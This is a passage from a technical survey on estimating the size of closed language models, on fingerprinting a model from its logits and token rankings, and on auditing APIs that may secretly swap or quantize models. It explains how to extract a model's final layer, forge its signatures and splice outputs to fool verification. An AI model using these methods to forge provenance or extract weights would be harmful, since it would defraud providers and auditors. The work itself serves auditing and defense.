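Guessing has the opposite effect and raises the estimate, because some guesses will be right by luck. When GPT-4.1 didn't get a harder question right, it gave a wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time rather than saying it didn't know. Li takes no points off for wrong answers, and GPT-4.1 then comes out about four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7. If each wrong answer loses a full point, the two tie at 1.2 trillion parameters. Li reasonably prefers no penalty because it leaves nothing to tune, but a quarter-point penalty fits the open models better and narrows the band from a factor of 3.2 to 2.6.

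An earlier version of the paper, which put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, used a penalty and got much worse results. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) examined that version in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found that Li's code raised any negative tier score to zero. This raised the scores of small models that guessed badly on hard questions, which flattened the line and made high-scoring models look larger. They also judged that about 10% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Fixing both problems substantially reduced the estimates for frontier models.

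Li accepted the criticism. The July version drops the penalty and 89 of the questions, and its central estimate for GPT-5.5 is about half the original. A change that large is a good reason to quote the bands instead of the central estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC still think the basic idea is sound, and the results on open models support their view.

### Lower bounds from famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how often it correctly predicts the next word in well-known texts. The method prompts the model with fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 works, including *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Larger models tend to get more of the next words right. Nearly every model has seen these texts many times, so differences in training data should matter less than they do for obscure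 facts.

Testing one model takes 123,000 prompts and produces 444 accuracy figures. A standard technique, principal component analysis, compresses these into the single number z that best separates the models from one another. Nikolić then fits a curve to 19 dense open models:

$$\hat{N} = 41.18\,e^{0.62z}\ \text{billion parameters}$$

When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction fell within a factor of two of the true size. Nikolić therefore uses half the predicted size as a lower bound. For a second lower bound, Nikolić compares the target with each dense model text by text and takes the size of the largest model that the target beats by more than chance would explain. Nikolić reports the higher of the two bounds.

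In the test on 16 mixture-of-experts models, no lower bound exceeded the model's true size. But the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of that size with no obvious pattern, so multiplying them by a fixed factor wouldn't give a reliable estimate. The bounds also aren't guaranteed to hold. Sixteen successes out of sixteen are compatible with a failure rate as high as 17%, and the curve put WizardLM-2 8x22B at 302 billion parameters when it has 176 billion, so that bound was valid only because the method halves the curve's estimate.

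For closed models, the bounds include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash and 217 billion for GPT-5.3. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 share a bound of 111 billion. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger and found other ways to improve them.

That inference is weak because 111 billion is the size of Command A, the largest dense model that OpenAI's three models beat. Four of the open mixture-of-experts models got the same bound, though their true sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion parameters. OpenAI's three models could differ just as much in size.

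### Estimates from price and speed

The oldest approach is to work out how large a model the provider could afford to run at the advertised price and observed speed. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used this approach in its 2024 article *Frontier Language Models Have Become Much Smaller*.

Generation speed puts an upper limit on a model's active parameter count, because the hardware normally has to read every active weight from memory to produce a token. Suppose a provider's hardware can read 10 trillion bytes per second and a customer receives 100 tokens per second. The hardware can then read at most 100 billion bytes per token, which is enough for 100 billion active parameters at 8 bits each, 50 billion at 16 bits or 200 billion at 4 bits. The customer usually doesn't know the precision or the hardware. Some providers also use a small model to draft several tokens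 that the large model checks at once, which raises the speed and makes the large model look smaller than it is.

Estimating model size from prices requires even more assumptions. A price is an upper limit on the provider's cost only if the provider isn't selling at a loss, and the cost per token depends on how many customers share each chip. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged 20 times as much for input to GPT-5.6 Sol as to GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol is presumably the larger model, but its higher price could reflect a higher profit margin as well as a higher cost.

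Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more, and Nikolić considers them unreliable because they depend so heavily on guesses about hardware and pricing. An advantage is that their errors have little to do with the model's knowledge or refusals. Li suggests combining them with knowledge scores to narrow the range. But speed mainly reflects active parameters and knowledge mainly reflects total parameters, so a large gap between the two estimates might be a sign of a mixture of experts.

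### How the estimates compare

OpenAI confirmed the widths that Carlini's team found. Neither Li nor Nikolić reports a comparable check, on a closed model whose developer has confirmed its size. The next best thing is to see whether the two methods agree:

| Model | Li's 90% band | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's curve, before halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion | 433 billion | 866 billion |
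| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion | 405 billion | 563 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion | 163 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion | 122 billion |

Li's bands are consistent with every lower bound, but the bounds are too loose to rule out much. The last column is more informative. Nikolić's curve typically gave a little over 40% of the true size for the 16 open mixture-of-experts models, so it should also underestimate these closed models if they are mixture-of-experts models. That could easily explain the gap for GPT-5.4.

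GPT-4.1 is harder to explain. For its true size to fall within Li's band, the curve's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of at least 5.5, a larger error than for any of the 16 open models. Li's figure is probably too high, and the likely reason is that GPT-4.1 tends to guess. If wrong answers lost a full point, Li's band for GPT-4.1 would start at about 450 billion parameters, and the two estimates would no longer conflict.

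The estimates disagree most for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson and colleagues guessed about 7 billion active parameters, and Nikolić's curve gives 17 billion in total. Li reports a score of 62.2%, which corresponds to 245 billion parameters on the calibration line, with a band from roughly 77 to 780 billion. A mixture of experts could in principle have 7 billion active parameters out of 245 billion, but it would use only one parameter in 35 for each token, compared with one in nine for Qwen 3 30B-A3B. The three estimates may also concern different versions of the model, since OpenAI sold several under that name.

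## Do a model's outputs carry a signature of its weights?

Researchers call a property of a model's outputs a signature if it follows from the weights and differs from one model to the next. A customer could use a signature to identify which model wrote an answer. Even a perfect estimate of the model's size wouldn't be enough for this, since many models have the same size. Researchers have found three signatures that arise without anyone deliberately adding them, and all three come from the final layer.

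### Checking an output against a model's image

A model can only produce logits that lie in its image, the d-dimensional space that its final layer W allows, so anyone who knows the image can test whether an output could have come from the model. For example, the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) are about 0.58 away from the nearest point in the four-token model's image, which is about (1.33, 1.67, 3, −0.33), so some other model must have produced them.

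False matches are unlikely because two images hardly ever overlap. Two planes through the origin in four dimensions normally meet only at the origin, and so do two 512-dimensional images in a space of 50,304 dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues tested this linear signature in 2024 on Pythia-70m, which has those dimensions. They took one output from the checkpoint saved after 120,000 training steps and tried to rebuild it as a weighted sum of outputs from various Pythia checkpoints. This worked only with outputs from the same checkpoint, and even the checkpoints just before and after it left a clear error.

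The tester doesn't need to know the prompt, because a prompt changes the hidden state but not W. An auditor could use the test to catch a company that sells someone else's open-weight model in breach of its licence, even if the company hides the model behind its own system prompt.

Finlayson and colleagues warn that such a company could escape detection by fine-tuning the model slightly. Whether that works depends on which layers it changes. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma with LoRA, a cheap method that adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. They changed only the attention layers in some versions and only the last layer in others, then compared 300 outputs from each version with the original model's image:

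| Model tested | Average distance from Gemma's image | New directions among 300 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.003 | 1 |
| Gemma with new attention weights | 0.0001 to 0.004 | 1 |
| Gemma with a new last layer | 660,000 to 750,000 | 11 to 22 |
| "Gemma-2", a later version with different training | 550,000 | 300 |

Changing the attention layers did not change the signature. Two models with the same final layer therefore share a linear signature, however much their other layers differ.

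The distance is a poor guide to how closely two models are related, since the lightly altered copies of Gemma ended up further away than Gemma-2. The last column is much better. If LoRA changes W to W + AB, where A has r columns, each output becomes Wh + A(Bh). It lies in the old image plus at most r extra directions, and r was between 16 and 64 in these tests. An unrelated model adds a new direction with every output. (The single new direction in the first two rows comes from the constant that separates logprobs from logits.)

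This second test detects theft if the thief uses LoRA, but probably not if the thief retrains every weight in the last layer. Even a small change across all those weights can tilt the image in all its directions at once, as ordinary training did between the Pythia checkpoints.

Copying a linear signature is easy. A forger who has extracted the four-token model's image can pick any logits for A and B, say 5 and 1, and calculate 6 for C and 4 for D. The result passes the test even though the model never produced it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that extracting the image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500, or $2,700 if the API's answers varied between copies of the model.

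### Checking the distance to the ellipsoid

Normalization puts a further restriction on outputs. It places the hidden states on a sphere, which the final layer stretches into an ellipsoid inside the image. In their 2025 paper on signatures, Finlayson and colleagues test an output by running the last steps of the model backwards and checking whether the result lands on the sphere:

$$\hat{x} = \big((CW)^{+}\,C\ell - \beta\big) \oslash \gamma, \qquad \text{distance} = \left|\,\frac{\lVert \hat{x} \rVert}{\sqrt{d}} - 1\,\right|$$

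Here ℓ is the list of logprobs, C subtracts the average, and the pseudoinverse (CW)⁺ undoes the multiplication by CW. The symbol ⊘ means division entry by entry, which undoes the scale γ. For a genuine output, the distance is zero apart from rounding and the small ε in the normalization formula.

If the four-token model normalizes its hidden states to length √2, the squares of A's and B's logits must add up to 2. The forged logits (5, 1, 6, 4) give 26, so they fail this test even though they lie in the image.

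Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss 20B, along with an earlier checkpoint of Olmo 2. They first forged the linear signature by moving each model's outputs into every other model's image. The true source still had the smallest distance by several orders of magnitude, and the test clearly distinguished the two Olmo checkpoints.

This is good evidence that outputs don't land on another model's ellipsoid by accident. But nobody in the experiment tried to forge an output that lies on another model's ellipsoid, so the results don't show how well the test resists forgery.

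The test needs logprobs for at least d tokens. With fewer, the ellipsoid flattens into a solid region, much as a hollow ball casts a filled-in shadow. Any output outside that region must come from another model, but being inside it doesn't identify the source. Temperature rescales the whole ellipsoid, so a verifier who doesn't know the temperature has to check several outputs together, since almost any single output in the image would fit some temperature.

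### What it would cost to forge an ellipsoid

The obvious way to forge this signature is to collect enough outputs to work out the ellipsoid, then generate new points on it. An ellipsoid in d dimensions has about d²/2 unknown numbers, so the forger needs about that many outputs. If the API reveals only a few logprobs per query, the total cost grows slightly faster than the cube of the width. Finlayson and colleagues calculated these costs from OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

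| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | about $1,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (estimated upper limit) | 10.8 million | about $150,000 |
| Llama 3 70B, at gpt-4-turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | about $16 million |

The forger then has to fit the ellipsoid, which takes time proportional to d⁶. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on 64 CPUs for widths from 8 to 256 and extrapolated to 254 years for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 16,167 years for one with 70 billion. Their 4-year estimate for babbage-002 seems to assume a width of 2,048. At the confirmed width of 1,536, the same scaling gives about eight and a half months.

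They advise readers to treat these extrapolations cautiously, and the times make forgery look harder than it is. A simpler way to fit the ellipsoid, which Carlini and colleagues used on Pythia-14M, is to solve a set of linear equations. A model with a width of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million equations with as many unknowns, and solving them takes roughly 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic steps. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second could do that within hours, if it had the roughly 560 terabytes of memory needed to hold the equations. Rounding errors might still ruin the result, and this simpler fit sometimes failed on small models. But the obstacle is the price of computing, which falls over time. Finlayson and colleagues call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable because they can't rule out a shortcut that avoids fitting the ellipsoid.

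There is a partial shortcut for forging a single output. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, the image imposes about 96,000 equations on an output, and the ellipsoid adds only one more. A forger who already has the image therefore has one number left to get right. If the model has no shift β, as is usual with RMSNorm, that number is a scaling factor. Multiplying the forged logits (5, 1, 6, 4) by 0.277 puts them on the ellipsoid without changing their order. The forger can't calculate 0.277 without knowing the ellipsoid, but could find it by trial and error if allowed to submit guesses. If the verifier accepts errors of up to one in a million, a few million guesses would probably be enough, so the verifier would have to limit the number of attempts.

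### Which rankings a model can produce

The third signature requires only the order in which a model ranks its tokens. It works because a given W allows few of the possible orders. In the four-token model, each hidden state is a point in a plane, and each pair of tokens has a line through the origin along which their logits are equal. Crossing the line swaps the two tokens in the ranking. Four tokens make six pairs, and six distinct lines would cut the plane into 12 sectors with one ranking each. In this model, three of the lines coincide because A's logit is always halfway between those of C and D, so there are only 8 sectors.

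Without such coincidences, the number of possible rankings Q depends only on v and d:

$$Q(v,d) = Q(v-1,\,d) + (v-1)\,Q(v-1,\,d-1)$$

For seven tokens and a width of 3, this gives 352 of the 5,040 conceivable orders, or 7%. The share shrinks extremely fast as models grow. In their 2026 paper on rankings, Finlayson and colleagues calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 400 can produce about 10²⁶⁰⁸ of the 10¹³⁰²⁷¹ conceivable rankings. If models' rankings were scattered at random, two models would almost never share one.

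Trained models aren't random, so the researchers checked. They took 100 full rankings from a late checkpoint of Pythia 70M, which has a width of 512. For each ranking, they used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find out whether any hidden state could produce the same ranking with a different W. When none could, they looked for the smallest k at which the top k tokens were already impossible:

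| Final layer tested | Where the ranking becomes impossible |
|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | never, apart from occasional numerical errors |
| One training step later | above k = 512 |
| The finished model | somewhat below 512 |
| A Pythia 70M trained on slightly different data | typically around 370 |
| Random weights | below 100 |

The training step changed no weight by more than 0.000122, but afterwards the model couldn't produce any of the 100 full rankings. Lowering the precision of the weights had the same effect. Any change to the final layer's weights alters the signature completely. The researchers write that this is true of all the model's weights, but the rankings that W allows don't depend on the layers below it. Fine-tuning those layers alone would therefore leave this signature intact, as it did with Gemma's linear signature.

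Short rankings don't distinguish similar models. The researchers took one ranking from an Olmo 3 model with a width of 4,096 and tested whether the instruction-tuned version of the same model could produce it. The order of the top 2,480 tokens fits both models, and the ranking becomes impossible for the instruction-tuned version at 2,481. The boundary will vary between rankings, but 2,480 tokens is more than 100 times the length of the top-20 list that some of OpenAI's models return. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers return the top d tokens, where d is the model's width. That should be enough to show the signature and too few to expose the final layer. Customers would then know the width and receive thousands of tokens at each position.

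### Why the ranking signature is hard to copy

To copy the whole signature, a forger would need a matrix that allows the same rankings as the hidden W. Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding such a matrix is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, a class that includes many scheduling and routing problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

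A width of 2 is enough for the proof. As the hidden state turns through half a circle, starting just above the horizontal axis, the ranking of tokens A, B and C from the four-token model changes from CAB to CBA, then to BCA, and then to BAC. Each step swaps two neighbours, each pair swaps exactly once, and the last ranking is the reverse of the first.

With five or more tokens, some sequences of rankings follow these rules even though no set of points in the plane produces them. Mathematicians have shown that deciding whether any set of points produces a given sequence is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The forger's task is at least as hard as this problem, because an algorithm for the forger's task would solve both. Given the rankings in the sequence and their reversals, the algorithm would find a two-column matrix that produces them, if one existed, and the rows of that matrix would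 be the points.

The NP-hardness guarantee applies only to the worst case, and many NP-hard problems are manageable on typical examples. Nobody knows how hard forgery typically is. The researchers tried to forge a small random matrix, with 128 tokens and a width of 64, by adjusting a second matrix until it produced the same rankings. With 48 rankings to match, three of five attempts succeeded, but the successful copies couldn't produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original. With more than 50 rankings to match, the fitting generally failed. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one fairly simple attack.

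The proof also doesn't settle whether someone could forge a single ranking without copying the whole set, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge. A trivial forgery is quite easy. Each possible ranking normally has at least d possible neighbours that differ from it by one swap. For Pythia 70M, a forger who swaps two adjacent tokens at random in a genuine ranking would therefore get another possible ranking at least 1% of the time. A useful forgery would presumably have to change much more of the ranking.

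### Proving that leaked weights are real

Suppose a file appears online that is said to contain the weights of a closed model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that if the model's API returned long enough rankings, anyone could collect a few and check whether the file's final layer, W, could produce them. Each check takes two to three minutes for a model the size of Olmo 3. If W can't produce the rankings, it isn't the final layer that the API is using. If it can, whoever leaked the file must have had the real final layer.

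The simplest way to check whether a leaked model is the one behind an API is to run it on the same prompts and compare the answers. But a provider's hidden system prompt would change the API's answers, and the ranking test works without knowing that prompt.

A pass would authenticate only the final layer, because a file with a genuine W and random numbers everywhere else would also pass. Genuine weights will fail on full rankings if the provider has trained the model a little further since the leak. In that case, a boundary k near or above the width points to a close relative of the current model.

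The proof also assumes that the forger has seen only rankings. If the API ever gave out enough logprobs, an outsider could have recovered the final layer up to an unknown change of coordinates, which doesn't affect which rankings are possible. The layers that Carlini and colleagues recovered from ada and babbage had typical errors of 0.0005 to 0.0007 per weight, several times the largest change in the Pythia training step. A forged file with errors that large would probably fail on full rankings, though it might pass on shorter ones.

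### Settling disputes about an output

The ellipse signature could also help settle who produced a harmful answer. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that requires providers to give their models' ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user sues over an answer and the provider denies that its model wrote it, the third party can check whether the user's saved logprobs lie on the ellipsoid, without needing the prompt or the rest of the model.

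The scheme resembles a message authentication code, in which two parties share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a tag for each message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and checks that it matches. Here the ellipsoid is the key and the position of the logprobs is the tag. Anyone who holds a shared key can also forge messages, so a leak from the third party would make the evidence worthless.

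A dishonest user could attack the scheme without forging anything, by collecting genuine outputs from many conversations and splicing them together so that the top tokens form any text they choose. Every position would pass the test. Finlayson and colleagues propose two defences. The provider could keep a database of every output, though this might be too expensive. Or the third party could use a model that reconstructs the preceding text from logprobs to check whether the second half of the answer followed the first.

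Another difficulty is that logprobs show how likely each token was, not which one the software sampled. The user would also need to have saved the complete logprobs before any dispute arose. For a 500-token answer and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 50 million numbers, or about 200 megabytes.

Providers could instead attach an ordinary cryptographic signature to each answer, and Finlayson and colleagues agree that its guarantees would be stronger. They prefer the ellipsoid because models' outputs already carry this signature, so providers wouldn't have to add anything. That advantage mostly disappears in their example, where the law has to require providers to submit the ellipsoid and the API has to return full logprobs. The ellipsoid's remaining advantage is that it ties the answer to a particular final layer, whereas an ordinary signature proves only that the provider sent the answer.

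## Can a customer tell which model an API is serving?

The signatures of a model's final layer could often identify the model, but measuring them requires thousands of logprobs or very long rankings, and many APIs return only text. A customer can still look for statistical differences in what models write. This is easier if the provider names its model and the customer has a copy they trust. Someone who rents Llama from a hosting company, for example, can download Meta's weights and compare their outputs with the API's. If the model is unnamed, the customer has to search a list of candidates, which may not include the right one.

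### Testing an API against a trusted copy

A model rarely gives the same answer twice, so a single mismatch doesn't show that an API is serving a different model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts several times to both the API and a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

To measure how similar two answers are, they line them up and count the positions where the characters match. The distance between the two samples is then

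$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where the first term is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, the second is the same for the API, and the third is the average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other. Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. If both sources run the same model, answers match across the sources about as often as within them, and D is close to zero.

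To find out whether a given distance is surprisingly large, the customer mixes all the answers together, splits them at random and calculates D again. Suppose the trusted copy answers a prompt with "cat" and "car", and the API answers with "dog" and "dot":

| Split | Similarity within each group | Average similarity between groups | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, car / dog, dot (the real one) | 2 and 2 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
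| cat, dot / car, dog | 1 and 0 | 1 | −1 |
| cat, dog / car, dot | 0 and 0 | 1.25 | −2.5 |

The real split has the largest distance, but with only three possible splits, that would happen a third of the time by chance. Hundreds of answers can be split in far more ways, so the customer can compare the real split with a random sample of them. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the customer can conclude that the sources differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

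Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, using 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. The test detected quantized and watermarked versions with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text later.) It caught essentially all complete swaps of one model for another, except swaps between Llama models, some of which it detected only about 75% of the time.

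In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. They accepted an endpoint if it matched Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and 11 matched neither. Four of these were Perplexity's and three were Amazon's.

A customer can't tell from the test why an endpoint differs. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which could mean that Perplexity served a different model. It could also mean that Perplexity ran the real model at a lower temperature than the customer requested, which would make its answers more alike. In the examples the team printed, Perplexity's three answers to one prompt were unusually alike, and all named the same publisher and year.

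Passing is also weak evidence that a provider serves a model at full precision. Together AI passed every test even though it disclosed using quantization, which affects outputs. Only one other provider disclosed any change that affects outputs. Liang co-founded Together AI, and the paper states that the team didn't share its results with any provider before publication.

### One answer per prompt

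A provider that noticed the same Wikipedia fragment arriving ten times could answer those requests with the real model and everyone else's with a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to spot because it uses ordinary user questions and sends each one to the API only once.

The customer also runs the trusted copy 100 times on each question, then scores those 100 answers and the API's answer. Each token's score is the log of its rank in the trusted copy's predictions, so the top choice scores log 1, which is zero, and the second choice scores log 2. An answer's score is the average over its tokens. The customer then notes where the API's score falls among the other 100.

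If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so over 100 questions the positions should be spread evenly. If they cluster near the top, the API keeps returning tokens to which the trusted copy assigns low probability. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard way to compare a set of numbers with an expected distribution, measures how far the positions are from an even spread.

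This method requires the trusted copy's logits, so it works only for open-weight models. Gao's test requires only text, so a customer who buys a closed model from a reseller could use the developer's official API as the trusted source.

### How well text reveals quantization

Zhu and colleagues compared both tests on quantized models. They varied the share of answers that came from the quantized version from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over the whole range:

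| Model | Bits per weight | Rank-based test | Gao's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 5% | 4% |

A test that ignored the answers and flagged a change 5% of the time would score 5%, so 8-bit quantization was practically undetectable for Mistral and Gemma. Li cites a similar 2025 finding by Cai and colleagues that text-based tests are about 50% accurate at detecting quantization, which is no better than guessing between two versions of a model.

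These results look worse than the 77.4% that Gao's team reported, but the conditions were different. Gao's team used about 250 answers, compared tokens rather than characters in that experiment, and sampled at temperature 1. Zhu's team allowed 100 answers of at most 30 tokens at temperature 0.5, which makes small changes in the probabilities less likely to show up in the text. A customer who sampled more text could probably detect more, but 8-bit quantization changes the outputs so little that they might need much more text.

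### When an honest provider fails the test

Both tests check whether the API's answers follow exactly the same distribution as the trusted copy's, so many honest providers would fail. In one of Zhu's audits, Gao's test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the flag rate fell to 21%.

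Providers also add system prompts, which can change the style of every answer without changing the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such prompts on five open models. Gao's test wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time, and the rank-based test 53%.

Wang's team looked for a behavior that system prompts change less. For example, they asked the model to schedule a meeting and offered it several calendar tools that do the same job under different names. Models have stable preferences among such tools. With 20 of these choices, each repeated 50 times, the method distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models. Its false-alarm rate was 7% when system prompts were added. The method only works on models that can call tools, and a provider could still use the system prompt to tell the model which tool to prefer.

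Whether the 67% count as false alarms depends on what the customer wants to know. A customer trying to reproduce an experiment may care about a hidden system prompt as much as the weights. But if they suspect fraud, they only want to know whether the provider is running the advertised model, so their test has to tolerate every setting an honest provider might use.

### Providers that swap only some answers

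A dishonest provider could use the real model for nine requests in ten and a cheaper substitute for the tenth. Only about 20 of 200 answers would then come from the substitute, and they could easily shift the average less than a legitimate change in temperature would.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deal with this by looking for individual answers that don't fit. They run the advertised model on each returned answer and calculate how surprising it is:

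$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here s is the surprisal, or negative logprob, of the token the API returned at position t. H and σ² are the mean and variance of the model's surprisal at that position. In the "Paris" example, H is 0.83, so "Paris" at 0.41 is less surprising than average and "located" at 2.41 is much more surprising.

An honest provider that uses a higher temperature makes all its answers somewhat more surprising, so the method searches for the temperature at which the z values of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the shared shift. Answers from another model tend to have high z values even after this correction, so the method counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

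The team set the limit by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and lower precision. They made it high enough for all of these to pass, at between 5 and 8 answers out of 200. The choice of configurations matters a lot. When the team left out the repetition penalties, the method flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

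The team checked false alarms on 26 real endpoints that they judged honest, and the highest rate was 6.9%. They simulated swaps by mixing answers from a substitute into answers from the advertised model. With 200 requests and one answer in ten swapped, the detection rates included:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
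| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a mixture of experts | 89% | 100% |

An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics chip. Once their limits also had to accept every honest configuration, Gao's test and the rank-based test caught none of the swaps that the team tried them on. The company was comparing its own method with its own adaptations of the older ones, so the exact gap should be treated with some caution.

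In the fourth row, the detection rate never rose above 7%, even when a quarter of the long answers came from the developer's Qwen3.6-27B. The method easily detected the same model when the third party offered it, so the way the third party ran the model must have contributed to the 69%.

API-TAIL requires the advertised model's weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method called IRIS that needs only text and access to an endpoint the customer trusts. IRIS prompts the model for coin flips, random digits or short random strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favoring certain digits or avoiding repeats. A classifier trained on 179 features of these strings estimates the probability that each answer came from the advertised model.

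IRIS treats an answer that looks very unlike the advertised model as a "tell", and it uses the share of tells to estimate how many requests the provider swaps. If a is the share of tells from the real model, q the share from the substitute and f the share the customer sees, the estimated share of swapped requests is

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{f - a}{q - a}$$

For example, if the real model produces telltale outputs 2% of the time, the substitute 62% and the API 20%, the provider is answering about 30% of requests with the substitute.

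The number of queries a customer needs to detect swapping depends on how often the real model produces tells, the outputs that suggest a substitute model. If it almost never does, a few tells are enough to expose the provider, and halving the share of swapped requests doubles the number of queries needed. For a typical pair of sufficiently different commercial models, IRIS needed about 8 queries to detect 40% swapping and 64 to detect 5%. If the real model also produces many tells, the customer has to detect a small change in their frequency, and halving the share quadruples the number of queries.

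In a test with a fixed budget of 80 queries, IRIS detected 30% swapping 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. The 85% is an average over 218 of the 272 pairs, because the researchers excluded 54 whose answers were too similar. If IRIS detected no swapping in those 54, the detection rate across all 272 pairs would be 68%.

IRIS is largely insensitive to temperature but very sensitive to other details of how a model is run. When it compared providers offering the same open-weight model, it found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs, which the paper attributes to quantization and low-level software. A customer who uses one provider as the trusted source for checking another could therefore mistake an ordinary technical difference for a different model. IRIS's requests for random digits are also easier to spot than the everyday questions that API-TAIL and the rank-based test use,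 so a dishonest provider might learn to send them to the real model.

### Putting a name to an unknown model

The best-known tool for this is LLMmap, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese. It sends the API a few questions that different models tend to answer differently. A trained network turns the replies into a list of numbers, and LLMmap picks the known model whose list is closest. The published version covers 42 models and, according to Li, is right more than 95% of the time.

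*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used an extended version of LLMmap to investigate "shadow APIs", services that resell closed models without official permission, often in countries the developers don't serve. The researchers identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They then audited eight models at each of three services, and 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised.

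The researchers tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model. It was right 96% of the time, with false alarms in 3% of honest cases. At that rate, one would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints. But some of the 11 mismatches make little sense as fraud, because a reseller saves no money by supplying a more expensive model than the one advertised. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" matched GPT-4o, and another's "GPT-5-mini" matched GPT-5.

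At two of the three services, the closest match for the model sold as GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters. Gao's test also detected differences between both services' answers to mathematics and science questions and those of the official GPT-5. This is good evidence that neither service was passing requests on to the official model with the same settings.

The LLMmap match is weaker evidence that the model was GLM-4-9B. LLMmap returns the closest model on its list, and for one of these endpoints the distance to that model was the largest in the study. The same service scored only 2.64 points below the official APIs on average, across all eight models and two difficult science and mathematics tests. If a 9-billion-parameter model had been answering for GPT-5 throughout, its scores alone should have made that gap larger. A model missing from the list, or a service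 that changed models between tests, would fit the evidence better. According to the study, such a match supports an identification but doesn't prove it.

Even a correct match doesn't guarantee the performance of the official API. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's API. A reseller could cause such a drop by limiting the model's reasoning, for example.

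In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) surveyed ten gateways, which are services that sell many companies' models through one API. They asked 55 questions, five times each, and trained a classifier on features of the answers such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and the use of mathematical notation. The classifier recognized 97% of the official GPT-5's answers. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognized between 13% and 97% of the answers, and at three of them it recognized fewer than half.

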